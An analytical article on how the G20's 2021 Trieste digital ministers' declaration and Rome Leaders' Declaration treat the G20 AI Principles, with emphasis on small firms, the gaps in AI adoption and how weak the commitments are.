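# Artificial intelligence in the G20 Rome Leaders' Declaration and the Trieste digital ministers' declaration of 2021

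## The G20 and its AI Principles before 2021

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Its leaders meet once a year and issue a declaration of their joint plans. In June 2019, G20 ministers adopted the G20 AI Principles, a short non-binding text on how people should build, run and govern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021, under Italy's presidency, the digital ministers in Trieste and the leaders in Rome promised to carry out those Principles, mainly to help small firms and start-ups. How far that promise committed members depended on the status of a G20 declaration and on what they had agreed to by the end of 2020.

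### What a G20 declaration is

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government began meeting as the G20 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. By its own account the G20 represents around 85% of world GDP and about two-thirds of the world's population, yet it has no permanent secretariat or staff. A different country holds the presidency each year and sets the agenda. The 19 member countries are divided into five groups, and the presidency rotates among the groups. Under this system it passed from Argentina (2018) to Japan (2019), Saudi Arabia (2020) and Italy (2021). The sitting president works with its predecessor and successor in a "troika". Without a permanent office, the G20 relies largely on the troika and on its habit of reaffirming earlier texts to maintain continuity between presidencies.

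Much of a leaders' declaration is worked out before the leaders meet. Each leader appoints a representative, called a sherpa. According to the G20, the sherpas oversee the year's negotiations and coordinate the substance for the summit. Under them are working groups of officials, including one on the digital economy. Ministers in each field usually meet weeks or months before the summit and adopt their own declaration, which the leaders' text can borrow from. The AI Principles reached the leaders this way. The trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019) met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and ended their statement by recommending its topics to their leaders. Less than three weeks later, in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 (2019) welcomed the statement and reused half of its central sentence on AI word for word.

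Members adopt these texts by consensus, which requires only that no participating member formally objects (Tsinghua CISS, 2025). A single government can therefore block a sentence, so drafters tend to settle on wording that the most reluctant member will accept. They often have to add phrases such as "as appropriate" and "in accordance with national priorities" to get a sentence included at all.

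G20 members reach agreements by consensus, but these agreements lack the force of international law, and their implementation depends on the political will of individual states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* No treaty underlies the forum. Members of such bodies still make "self-binding commitments", as The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* calls them, and *The G20 and Informal International Lawmaking* (Wouters and Geraets, 2013) treats the G20 as a case of informal lawmaking.

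Summit pledges are usually called "politically binding", the term Kirton and Warren (2024) use in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, which counts them for the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. In practice, a government that ignores a pledge risks embarrassment before its peers but faces no court or penalty. Ignoring any one pledge is also less embarrassing because there are so many. By Kirton and Warren's count, leaders have made an average of 196 commitments per summit, and they made 255 at Rome.

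### The five principles

The G20 AI Principles are an annex to the Tsukuba statement. Section 1 of the annex contains five principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", most of which address "AI actors". The annex does not define that term, but the G20 copied the text from the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies. The *Recommendation* defines AI actors as those who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including organisations and individuals that only deploy or operate one. For example, a company that trains a credit-scoring model and a bank that uses it are both AI actors.

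1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. This principle addresses all "stakeholders", a wider circle that includes the people whom AI affects. They should steer AI towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet, for example by extending human abilities, reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values from design to retirement of a system. Privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights are among the examples. They should also build in safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", meaning that a person can still decide.
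3. Transparency and explainability. AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work, and help those affected to understand the outcome. Anyone whom a decision harms should get enough plain information about its factors and logic to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse what a system did, and should manage risk at every phase.
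5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, according to their roles.

The annex doesn't define "trustworthy AI" beyond the five principles it must meet, and it doesn't specify how well a system must meet them. Four of the five include the proviso that conduct should fit the context and the "state of art", and the annex doesn't set a threshold for unreasonable risk or say who should judge it.

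"Human-centred AI" is even vaguer. The Tsukuba ministers used the phrase as a heading and tied it to Society 5.0, the Japanese government's vision of a society that uses digital technology to combine economic growth with solutions to social problems. They did not say what would make a system fail to be human-centred. The second principle, which refers to rights and a human decision-maker, comes closest to giving the phrase a meaning that someone could check.

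### The recommendations, and the verb in front of them

Section 2 recommends that governments consider long-term public investment in AI research and in open, representative datasets, and encourage private investment too. They should foster the infrastructure and data-sharing arrangements that AI depends on. They should also help trustworthy systems move from research into use, consider controlled environments for testing them, and adapt existing rules to encourage innovation and competition. (One such environment is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where firms may try out a product under adjusted rules.) Governments should train people to work with AI and support workers whom it displaces. They should cooperate across borders, promote common technical standards and develop comparable measurements, partly "to assess progress in the implementation of these principles".

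At the top of the annex, the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2. In diplomatic drafting, supporting a text means approving of it, while taking note of a text only acknowledges that it exists and implies neither approval nor any intention to act. Governments therefore approved demands that fall largely on companies and other AI actors, but only acknowledged the recommendations addressed to governments. The only provision about measuring progress is one of the Section 2 recommendations.

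The difference was deliberate. When the OECD surveyed G20 members a year later for its *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), it asked first about the principles that the G20 had "supported" and then, separately, about the recommendations of which it "took note". One likely reason for the weaker verb is that Section 2 includes a recommendation that governments work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", which would be awkward for a government outside the OECD to endorse.

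### From the OECD to the G20

The OECD's ministers had adopted their Recommendation on 22 May 2019, less than three weeks before Tsukuba. A group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society had done the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The G20 copied both substantive sections almost verbatim and left out the surrounding text. Like the G20 principles, OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but adherents are expected to do their best to implement them, and this one also instructed an OECD committee to report on implementation after five years. The G20 annex contains neither the expectation nor a reporting requirement, which makes it weaker than the Recommendation.

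The G20 brought the OECD principles to more countries. The original signatories, as the OECD (2019) announced, were its 36 member countries plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Six G20 countries had not signed, namely China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. On the opening day of the Tsukuba meeting, The Japan Times (2019) reported that attention centred on whether ministers could agree on the OECD principles, and pointed out that China and Russia had not signed them. The ministers did agree, and governments that had taken no part in adopting the OECD text raised no formal objection to a document that calls on AI actors to respect human rights and "democratic values".

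A government can accept references to human rights and democracy in a non-binding annex and interpret them in its own way. For the 2020 survey, China submitted eight AI governance principles from June 2019, which the OECD presented as covering all five G20 principles. The eight headings include fairness, privacy, and safety and controllability, but none mentions human rights or democracy. Still, China, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia all answered the survey, so the Principles gave them and the OECD members a common list against which to describe their policies. Later presidencies could also cite that list without reopening the argument over its wording.

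In May 2024 the OECD revised its own text. Among other changes, it added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and it moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to accountability. The Tsukuba annex did not change. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that G20 members backed US-led principles in September 2026, but these are a separate set.

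### The wording from Buenos Aires to Riyadh

G20 documents mentioned AI before the group had any AI principles. The Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge traces the theme to China's presidency in 2016, which placed AI within a "New Industrial Revolution". At Buenos Aires in December 2018, G20 leaders gave AI a single sentence, at the end of a paragraph on the digital economy, saying they would "continue our work on artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and new business platforms" (G20, 2018). The same paragraph opens with measures to boost micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs) but does not connect them with AI.

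The Tsukuba ministers made that connection. They promised to "provide an enabling environment for human-centered AI", with a particular focus on start-ups and on the adoption of AI by MSMEs, which they believed faced disproportionately high adoption costs. Italy's emphasis in 2021 therefore had a precedent from 2019.

At Osaka the leaders kept the ministers' opening words about public trust and confidence but changed how they referred to the Principles. The ministers had committed themselves to a human-centred approach "guided by" the Principles. The leaders committed themselves to a human-centred approach and said separately that they "welcome" the Principles, without promising to apply them. The G20 Research Group read the sentence the same way when it listed the summit's commitments, counting the human-centred approach as the pledge and putting the clause about the Principles in brackets.

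The digital ministers of the G20 (2020) met on 22 July 2020, under the Saudi presidency and during the pandemic, and put trustworthy AI first among their themes. After listing the benefits they hoped for, they named areas where AI could have "potential impacts": human rights, ethics, trust and security, digital inclusion, the future of work and the running of critical systems. The corresponding list from Tsukuba had included the labour market, privacy, security, ethics and new digital divides. The ministers added critical systems and human rights and left out privacy, which they covered elsewhere in their declaration. In the paragraph on AI, they proposed no action on any of these concerns.

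Their next paragraph went further than anything before it. The ministers said that they "support the G20 AI Principles". On the most natural reading, this support covers both sections, including the recommendations to governments, which the G20 had only noted in 2019. They then wrote, "We each commit to advance the G20 AI Principles, in accordance with national priorities." The word "each" makes this a separate commitment by every government. The closing phrase weakens the commitment considerably, because each government sets its own priorities. A member could concentrate on research funding, leave accountability for later, and still claim to have kept its word.

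As a "first step", the ministers noted an annex of national policy examples, which the Saudi presidency had compiled with the OECD's help. The annex lists kinds of action under each of the ten principles and recommendations. Examples include ethics principles and self-assessment guides for organisations under human-centred values, and directives on automated decision-making under transparency. For governments, it lists research centres, open data portals, advisory councils, guidance for regulators and digital lessons for children. It mentions MSMEs only as possible recipients of research grants. The annex is "not meant to be prescriptive", and including a policy does not imply that G20 countries endorse it.

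The annex is weak evidence of what the Principles had changed. In the survey behind it, governments listed policies that "aim at, or have the effect of" implementing the Principles, which could include ones they had planned anyway. Each government chose its own examples, up to two per question. Several had not yet taken effect, including Argentina's national AI plan, which was awaiting implementation, and Brazil's strategy, which was still out for public consultation. The ministers conceded that few policies had existed long enough to be evaluated.

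The OECD observed that few of the policies prioritised accountability or robustness, security and safety, compared with those centred on inclusive growth or human-centred values. This finding deserves more trust because it does not flatter the governments that supplied the material. The annex has a similar imbalance, with six kinds of action under research and development but two under safety and two under accountability.

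The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), from the Riyadh summit that November, kept little of the ministers' promise. AI again gets one sentence in the paragraph on the digital economy. The leaders said they would continue to promote discussions "to advance innovation and a human-centered approach" to AI, "taking note of" the annex of policy examples. The declaration mentions the Principles only in the title of that annex and leaves out the individual commitment to advance them. Leaders first made such a commitment at Rome, where they undertook to "advance the implementation" of the Principles. The G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022) later used that wording to grade their compliance.

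## The Trieste digital ministers' declaration of August 2021

Italy took over the presidency after the Riyadh summit and gave small firms more attention in the G20's work on AI than any earlier presidency had. The G20's digital ministers met in Trieste on 5 August 2021, some in person and some online, and adopted an eleven-page declaration with three annexes (G20, 2021). Its section on AI deals entirely with MSMEs and start-ups.

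### The meeting and its twelve actions

Giancarlo Giorgetti, Italy's minister of economic development, and Vittorio Colao, its minister for technological innovation and digital transition, chaired the meeting. Their ministries had also co-chaired the Digital Economy Task Force, whose officials had held talks since February in the lead-up to the meeting. The Italian G20 Presidency's *The G20 Meeting in Trieste Will Focus on Innovation* (2021) describes the task force's approach as "mutual learning" among governments with different laws and technologies, which helps explain why the declaration contains many shared examples but few common rules.

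Recovery from the pandemic was the theme of the whole agenda. The ministers observed that the pandemic had sped up the spread of advanced digital technology, but that countries, industries and firms had benefited unevenly. MSMEs lagged behind large firms in both adoption and productivity. The AI section makes the same argument about AI.

The G20's *The Digital Ministers Approve a Declaration Identifying 12 Actions* (2021) lists the twelve actions. Eight fall under the digital economy: digital production, AI for small firms, measurement, consumer protection, children, smart cities, internet access and cross-border data flows. Three fall under digital government: public services, digital identity and "agile" regulation, meaning rules that regulators can test and adjust as technology changes. Some of these are barely actions. On cross-border data flows, for example, the ministers only acknowledged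 a piece of OECD research.

The twelfth action turned the task force, which dated from Germany's 2017 presidency, into the Digital Economy Working Group. The Italian government's *The Declaration of G20 Digital Ministers* (2021) calls the new group permanent, and Colao counted it among the presidency's achievements. Under its terms of reference, however, members review the group's status every three years. The group meets at least twice a year under the sitting presidency and reports annually on its work. Its first listed task is "honouring commitments" from earlier summits and ministerial meetings, which brought the AI Principles within the remit of a standing body of officials. The terms don't require any member to report what it has done about the principles.

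### From reaffirmation to commitment

At the start of the AI section, the ministers reaffirmed their "willingness to implement" trustworthy AI and to commit to the human-centred approach of 2019, guided by the G20 AI Principles. Willingness to commit is slightly weaker than the commitment they had already made a year earlier. They also promised to build on the policy examples of 2020.

The ministers wrote that few firms used AI and that large gaps separated big firms from MSMEs, particularly in developing countries. The number of AI start-ups and the balance of men and women among entrepreneurs also varied widely between G20 members. The ministers expected start-ups to develop new applications and MSMEs to gain mostly as users, through higher productivity or new ways of doing business.

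The ministers then said that trustworthy AI should be human-centred, fair, transparent, robust, accountable, responsible, safe and secure, and should protect privacy. Most of these qualities correspond to one of the last four Principles, but the AI section omits parts of those Principles. It does not mention human rights, the rule of law or democratic values, all of which the second principle names, or the right of a person harmed by a decision to challenge it. The list of qualities is part of a sentence about the needs of small firms, and the stated purpose of that sentence is to encourage "competition, innovation, diversity and inclusion".

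The declaration then proposes remedies in two paragraphs. MSMEs need to get better at using data, and they need finance and skilled workers. Governments could help them obtain AI technology, encourage large firms to work with them, and open innovative public procurement to start-ups. Rules and standards should suit small firms, and regulatory sandboxes could let companies experiment. The ministers "acknowledge" needs, policies "could favour" access, and a good business environment "can be fostered", so the wording does not commit governments to any of these measures.

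Only the last sentence contains a promise, to keep "further advancing the implementation of the G20 AI Principles in the future". On balance, this promise is slightly firmer than the one made in 2020, but just as hard to enforce. It adds the word "implementation", which the leaders kept in Rome and which requires action, whereas a government could advance principles just by praising them. It also drops the phrase "in accordance with national priorities", which had given every member an easy excuse. However, the ministers no longer committed "each" of their governments, and "in the future" sets no date.

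### The Policy Examples and a small manufacturer

Annex 1, the Policy Examples, suggests ways governments can help small firms and start-ups adopt AI. It lists 17 kinds of measures in five groups and ends with a paragraph on sharing experience. It names no country, programme, budget or deadline.

A hypothetical 40-employee firm that makes brass valves helps illustrate the declaration's logic. Inspectors check every casting by eye, and the owner wonders whether cameras and image-recognition software would find cracks more reliably.

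**Awareness and skills.** The owner doesn't know what such a system can and cannot do, and nobody on the staff has run one. The annex suggests guidelines written specifically for MSMEs, as well as training programmes that connect them with universities. It adds that MSMEs should learn about the G20's overall approach to AI, which might introduce the valve maker to the Principles.

**Data.** The software has to learn from pictures of intact and cracked valves. The firm has produced thousands of both but photographed few and labelled none. Governments could set up public standards and data centres for some kinds of data, including AI training data. They could also reward large companies for sharing data with smaller ones in the same value chain. For example, a boiler manufacturer might pool inspection images from all its valve suppliers.

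**Finance.** The firm pays for cameras, software and training upfront, and any savings come later. Banks are more willing to lend against a lathe than against software or know-how. The annex therefore proposes making intangible assets easier to use as collateral, along with public schemes that share the risk with private investors.

**Technology and networks.** A 40-person firm has no laboratory and few contacts in AI research. Two of the proposed measures would help it directly: services that pass technology from universities to industry, and controlled environments where MSMEs can test AI systems. Testing also serves the fourth principle, which calls for robust systems, because it can reveal that a system misses cracks in poor light. Other measures in this group, such as access to specialised hardware, would help the start-up that builds the camera system more than the valve maker that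 buys it.

**Business environment.** The owner has little time to work out which rules apply. The annex recommends guidelines, standards and regulations that small firms can manage and that accord with the Principles. It also suggests regulatory sandboxes. These would help a start-up developing software to diagnose patients far more than the valve maker, whose use of a camera to check brass castings raises few regulatory questions.

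These measures are sensible, and many would suit a plan to help small firms adopt any new technology. They would do much more to help the valve factory adopt AI than to ensure that it uses AI responsibly. The annex mentions spreading a culture of "responsible AI", but it has no measure for inspectors who might be replaced by the cameras, even though the 2019 recommendations had asked governments to support displaced workers.

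### Whether small firms have caught up

The ministers gave no figures to support their diagnosis. In a separate section on statistics, they acknowledged that measurement of AI needed to improve, particularly of its spread and its economic effect, and they wanted indicators that countries could compare. They proposed more "sharing of experiences" but no specific indicator or target. The passage concerns the use of AI, not progress in carrying out the Principles.

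European data from the time support the ministers. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), 8% of EU firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2021. The share was 6% among small firms (10 to 49 workers), 13% among medium-sized ones (50 to 249) and 28% among large ones. Eurostat suggests that large firms may find AI easier to introduce, gain more from it through economies of scale and afford it more easily.

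Business use of AI has since grown quickly. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, 20.0% of EU firms used AI in 2025. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* cites Eurostat figures of about 55% for large firms and 17% for small ones. The OECD (2026) reports almost the same pattern for 2025 across the OECD countries with data. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from the small-business research association ICSB, gives the OECD-area figures for 2023.

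| Area and year | Small firms using AI | Large firms using AI | Gap in percentage points | Large firms' share divided by small firms' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2021 | 6% | 28% | 22 | 4.7 |
| EU, 2025 | 17% | 55% | 38 | 3.2 |
| OECD area, 2023 | 7.0% | 30.4% | 23.4 | 4.3 |
| OECD area, 2025 | 17.4% | 52.0% | 34.6 | 3.0 |

The gap between large and small EU firms has narrowed as a ratio but grown by more than half in percentage points. Large firms were nearly five times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2021 and about three times as likely in 2025. For a government worried about small firms missing out, the percentage-point gap and the delay matter more than the ratio, which falls easily when one group starts close to zero. In 2025, small firms had still not reached the 28% adoption rate that large firms had reached in 2021. The ministers' diagnosis that small firms lag still holds,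 although their diagnosis that few firms use AI is out of date.

Newer national figures show a similar pattern. Latvia's Central Statistical Bureau's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports that 62.9% of large Latvian firms and 15.3% of small ones use AI in 2026. In the United States, use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The American data include the smallest businesses, which Eurostat's survey leaves out although the term MSMEs covers them. These figures come mainly from rich countries, so they don't show whether the gap was a particular problem in developing ones, as the ministers claimed.

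Two surveys give much higher numbers for small firms, but neither shows that these firms have caught up. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* describes an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, 61% of which used at least one AI application. The OECD recruited them through online platforms, so the sample leans towards firms already comfortable with digital tools, and it classed 76% of the AI users as "novices". The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a figure of 42% from an EU survey, but that survey included mid-sized companies and counted "algorithmic management", software that helps to organise staff and does not always involve AI.

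The obstacles that firms report fit the Policy Examples fairly well. In a December 2025 OECD study, as summarised by The Next Web, half of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed named a lack of skills as their main barrier. Some 40% reported trouble with maintenance costs and 32% with hardware, while 26% could not understand the digital rules they had to follow. The Trieste finance measures fit less well, because they mostly help with the initial investment and do little about maintenance costs. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) adds lack of time, for which the annex offers little beyond lighter administrative burdens.

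The OECD suggests that the growth since 2021 may come from general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which a small firm can use without its own training data or a laboratory, so the Policy Examples should not be credited with it. The potential gain from the valve maker's cameras may be larger. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every European country studied between 2021 and 2025. Image recognition and process automation were the uses of AI most closely associated with higher labour productivity. This association does not prove that AI raised productivity, since productive firms may be quicker to buy it.

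### Children, bias and the research ministers

The ministers discussed some specific risks of AI outside the section on small firms. In the section on children, a new priority for the G20's digital work, they warned that AI and internet-connected devices process so much personal information that they expose children to "increased and complex privacy risks". They said companies whose services children may use should build in safety and privacy suited to children's ages. The ministers attached non-binding principles on children, drawn from another OECD recommendation, but these do not mention AI.

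In the part on digital government, the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to create the conditions for using digital technology and data in government, while managing risks to security, personal data and privacy as well as "bias in algorithms". This concerns governments' own systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. The AI section has no corresponding warning for a small firm buying recruitment software, for example, only the general requirement that AI be fair.

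The next day, 6 August, the research ministers of the G20 (2021) adopted their own declaration in Trieste. They were more explicit about rights, and said their work on ethics should be guided by needs that include protecting human rights, human dignity, privacy and personal data throughout the design and use of AI in research and education. A non-binding annex suggests raising awareness of bias in datasets and algorithms and making systems easier to explain.

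The first half of their main sentence on AI, affirming a commitment to the "responsible, trusted and secure development and use of AI", is in square brackets, which diplomats normally use for wording not yet agreed. The second half, outside the brackets, reads "we support a human-centred approach based on the G20 AI principles". The copy of the G20 declaration published by Japan's education ministry has the brackets in exactly the same place, so they are not a single website's mistake.

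Somebody may have forgotten to delete the brackets after a deal, or the clause may never have won full support. The published text doesn't show which, so only the words outside the brackets can safely count as agreed. In those words, the research ministers supported an approach based on the Principles and promised to explore how the Principles could be "further developed" for research and higher education. Unlike the digital ministers the day before, they did not commit to implementing them.

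## What the Rome leaders' declaration says about AI

The G20's leaders met in Rome on 30 and 31 October 2021, twelve weeks after the digital ministers had met in Trieste. The G20 Rome Leaders' Declaration (G20, 2021) has two sentences on AI, which make up paragraph 47 of 61, whereas the ministers had devoted six paragraphs and an annex to the subject.

### A small place in a long text

Only paragraph 47 of the declaration names AI, and it is 80 words long. In *An Analysis of the G20's Significant Performance at the 2021 Rome Summit*, Kirton (2021) counted 10,060 words in the declaration, so AI takes up less than 1% of it. Kirton assigned 26% of the text to development, 21% to climate change and 16% to health, with some overlap between subjects.

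The leaders' three working sessions covered the economy and health, climate and the environment, and sustainable development. Deccan Herald's news summary, *What did the G20 summit agree upon* (2021), highlighted climate, the pandemic, worries about the world economy and a "landmark tax deal". Under the deal, multinationals would pay a minimum tax of 15% and pay more of their tax where they earn their profits.

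AI looks more prominent in a count of commitments. *The 2021 G20 Rome Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2021) lists 225, the same total that Kirton gives. Health had the most, with 35, and the digital economy came second with 26, including three from paragraph 47. But the list contains only one commitment on taxation, the subject of the summit's biggest economic agreement, so the number of commitments on a subject is a poor guide to its importance at the summit.

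### Paragraph 47, clause by clause

The leaders begin by saying they are "well aware of the benefits" of responsibly developing and using trustworthy, human-centred AI. Those qualifications are the only caution in their paragraph on AI. The leaders name no possible harm, although their digital ministers had listed several areas of concern in 2020.

The leaders then promised, "we will advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles". This was a step forward, since leaders had welcomed the Principles at Osaka and barely mentioned them at Riyadh. "We will" is also firm language, which the leaders used elsewhere for their pledge to stop financing coal plants abroad. "Advance" is weaker, because a government can advance implementation by doing slightly more than it did the year before, and the leaders set no point at which the work would be complete. They also did not say whether they meant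 the recommendations to governments as well as the five principles, though the name "G20 AI Principles" most naturally covers both.

In doing this, governments are to consider "the specific needs of MSMEs and start-ups" to encourage competition and innovation. This could mean helping a five-person start-up meet the Principles, perhaps with a short template for documenting its training data. It could also mean expecting less of the start-up, which would take account of its needs but would not clearly advance the Principles.

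The next words, "as well as diversity and inclusion", are grammatically ambiguous. Warren treated them as a separate commitment to consider diversity and inclusion while implementing the Principles. The Trieste declaration suggests a different reading, because it lists competition, innovation, diversity and inclusion together as things to encourage. Neither declaration specifies who should be included, though the Trieste declaration mentions developing countries and the gender balance among entrepreneurs.

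The leaders also promise to consider the importance of international cooperation "to promote research, development and application of AI". They do not mention cooperation on safety, common rules or investigating systems that cause harm.

In the second sentence, the leaders welcome the Policy Examples for small firms. Elsewhere in the declaration they "endorse" a menu of policies on digital productivity and a set of guidelines on financing broadband. Endorsing a document comes closer to adopting its advice than welcoming its existence does, so the leaders kept some distance from the Policy Examples.

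### What changed between Trieste and Rome

Most of paragraph 47 comes from the declaration that the G20's digital ministers adopted in August. The leaders' staff heavily shortened the ministers' text and changed one idea.

| Subject | Trieste, August 2021 | Rome, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The Principles | Ministers "commit to further advancing the implementation" | Leaders "will advance the implementation" |
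| Small firms | "the specific needs of MSMEs and start-ups" | The same words |
| Qualities of AI | Nine, including fair, transparent, accountable and safe | "Trustworthy", "human-centered" and "responsible" |
| Purpose of cooperation | Including MSMEs through shared knowledge | Promoting AI research, development and application |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Suggested for AI | Absent |
| Measuring AI | Needs better, internationally comparable indicators | Absent |
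| Policy Examples | Welcomed | Welcomed |

The omission of the nine qualities matters less because the leaders promised to implement the Principles, which contain most of them. Paragraph 47 itself, however, mentions competition and innovation but not fairness, safety or privacy. The omission of measurement is more serious. Paragraph 50 of the Rome declaration deals with gaps in official data but does not mention AI.

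The Rome declaration's one substantial addition is cooperation to promote AI itself, from research to use. The Trieste declaration had described cooperation as a way for governments to learn from each other about helping small firms.

The main advance on AI at Rome was that the leaders promised for the first time to implement the AI Principles. Summaries often obscure this by saying that the declaration reaffirmed the Principles, which implies that the leaders only repeated an old position. On AI, it was the ministers who used the word "reaffirm", about their willingness to implement trustworthy AI. *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, attributes the word correctly. However, its summary of what the leaders agreed also obscures the advance, because it leaves out the promise to implement the Principles and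 keeps the phrases about innovation and inclusion.

### No date, number or named risk

Other parts of the declaration set specific targets and deadlines. In paragraph 28, the leaders promised to end international public finance by the end of 2021 for new coal power plants abroad that don't capture their emissions. Anyone with access to a state lender's records could check on 1 January 2022 whether a government had kept this promise. Paragraph 4 takes up the World Health Organization's goals of vaccinating at least 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021 and 70% by mid-2022, and asks health ministers to monitor progress. In paragraph 6, the leaders created a task force on pandemics and told it to report by early 2022. Paragraph 13 sets a deadline of 15 December 2023 for completing a review of members' financial quotas at the International Monetary Fund.

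The leaders set no deadline or numerical target in paragraph 47 and gave no one the job of reporting on it. In paragraph 54 they welcomed the new Digital Economy Working Group, the nearest thing to a responsible body, and invited digital ministers to continue their discussions "as appropriate". The group's tasks already included honouring past commitments, but the leaders did not ask it to report on the AI Principles.

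A date alone would not have fixed this. In paragraph 52, the leaders promise to "promote" universal and affordable internet access by 2025, but a government could promote access for four years while millions of its citizens remained offline. Still, because the promise has a date, critics can ask in 2025 what happened.

The declaration was vague on other subjects too. The leaders repeated a 2009 promise to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term", and Kirton complained that they again failed to say when or how.

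### The paragraphs around it

Several nearby paragraphs affect AI without naming it. In paragraph 48 the leaders supported "data free flow with trust", a Japanese idea that data should cross borders while governments protect privacy, security and intellectual property. How governments do this matters to developers who train AI on data from several countries. The leaders promised only to keep working on these problems and to look for common ground between national rules.

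The same paragraph, which follows the passage on AI, is much more concrete about harm online. The leaders promised to work in 2022 on internet safety and against online abuse, hate speech, violence and terrorism, "while protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms". They also recognised the responsibility of digital service providers. Large platforms use AI to recommend and remove posts, so some of this work would involve AI systems, but the leaders did not make that connection.

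Paragraph 51 commits governments to online public services that are "proactive", centred on people, simple to use and open to everyone. A proactive service might offer a benefit to a family that has not applied for it, which requires an agency to work out from its records who qualifies. Software that does this badly may repeatedly overlook the same kinds of family. The leaders kept the Trieste ministers' aim of better services and their protections for personal data in digital identity systems, but left out their reference to managing "bias in algorithms" in government.

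The leaders came closest to acknowledging dangers from AI in paragraph 53, where they promised to ensure that research, including research on digital technology, is responsible, safe and transparent, "taking into account the risks stemming from cutting-edge technologies". AI surely belongs among those technologies. But the promise covers how scientists carry out research, so it would not apply to a bank that buys a finished credit-scoring system. The paragraph also covers skills and shared ethical values, the first two themes of the research ministers' meeting in Trieste, according to Saudi Gazette's *G20 research ministers stress importance of digital transformation in education sector* (2021). The leaders thus took up two separate texts on technology, and the language about risk came from the one on research.

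### What outside groups had asked for

The G20 invites advice from "engagement groups" representing business, civil society, think tanks and others. The Think20, the group for think tanks, offered the most detailed plan for AI. In *Human-Centric AI*, Casalone, Floridi and colleagues (2021) proposed that every G20 government share an "ethics-by-design" method, in which officials consider ethics from the start of a system's design. The six authors came from the Pontifical Academy for Life, the University of Oxford and two IBM organisations.

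Their method starts with a common glossary and a set of "pillars", such as meaningful human control, transparency and fairness. Governments would then assess each pillar in each public function, such as health care or education, and place it on a scale of maturity. The G20 would choose the indicators so that countries could compare results. One suggested indicator for transparency is whether a government publishes the data on which it trained its algorithms. A health ministry that runs many algorithms and publishes the data for almost none would get a low mark. (The example also shows how hard good indicators are to choose, since a ministry may have excellent reasons not to publish patients' records.)

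Each government would next set its own target and draw up a plan with milestones and named people or bodies in charge. Casalone and colleagues wanted a new agency, G20-AI, to run the common parts and agree timelines with all members. Its ethics committee would be drawn from national ones.

The Think20 included much of this in T20 Italy's *Final Communiqué* (2021). The communiqué also proposed a Digital Stability Board to shape global standards for data, AI and digital platforms and monitor how governments applied them. None of these proposals appeared in the Rome declaration. Warren (2022), in *T20 2021 Recommendations Realized at the G20 Rome Summit*, compared the communiqué's 220 recommendations with the leaders' commitments and found at least a partial match for 76, including 11 of the 23 on the digital economy. The board, the shared AI framework and the ethics committee all scored −1,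 meaning no match.

Timing may explain part of this failure. The Think20 brief dates from September and the communiqué from early October, after ministers had settled most of the wording that leaders would use. The proposals were also politically difficult, since a forum without a permanent secretariat was unlikely to create an AI agency in the last weeks of a presidency.

Before the summit, CAIDP asked the leaders for a strong statement against algorithmic bias and for rules for buying AI that would protect fundamental rights. It also asked for "red lines" around practices such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people on their behaviour, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These requests needed no new institution, but the leaders adopted none of them.

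Business had made a broader request. *B20 hands over the B20 recommendations to G20 President Mario Draghi* (2021), from the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), lists a level digital playing field and a "trustworthy ecosystem" among the business group's priorities. Paragraph 47, which mentions competition, innovation and trustworthy AI, is consistent with those priorities, but the similarity does not prove that business shaped the text.

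### The price of agreement, or nothing to enforce

Arguably, paragraph 47 needed general wording for every member to accept it. Italy's digital task force had worked all year while "cognisant of the diverse normative approaches" of its members, according to an announcement republished by the G20 Research Group. The European Commission had proposed a binding AI law in April 2021, while other members had no such plan. Casalone and colleagues themselves expected that differences in values could lead governments to apply even a shared framework in very different ways.

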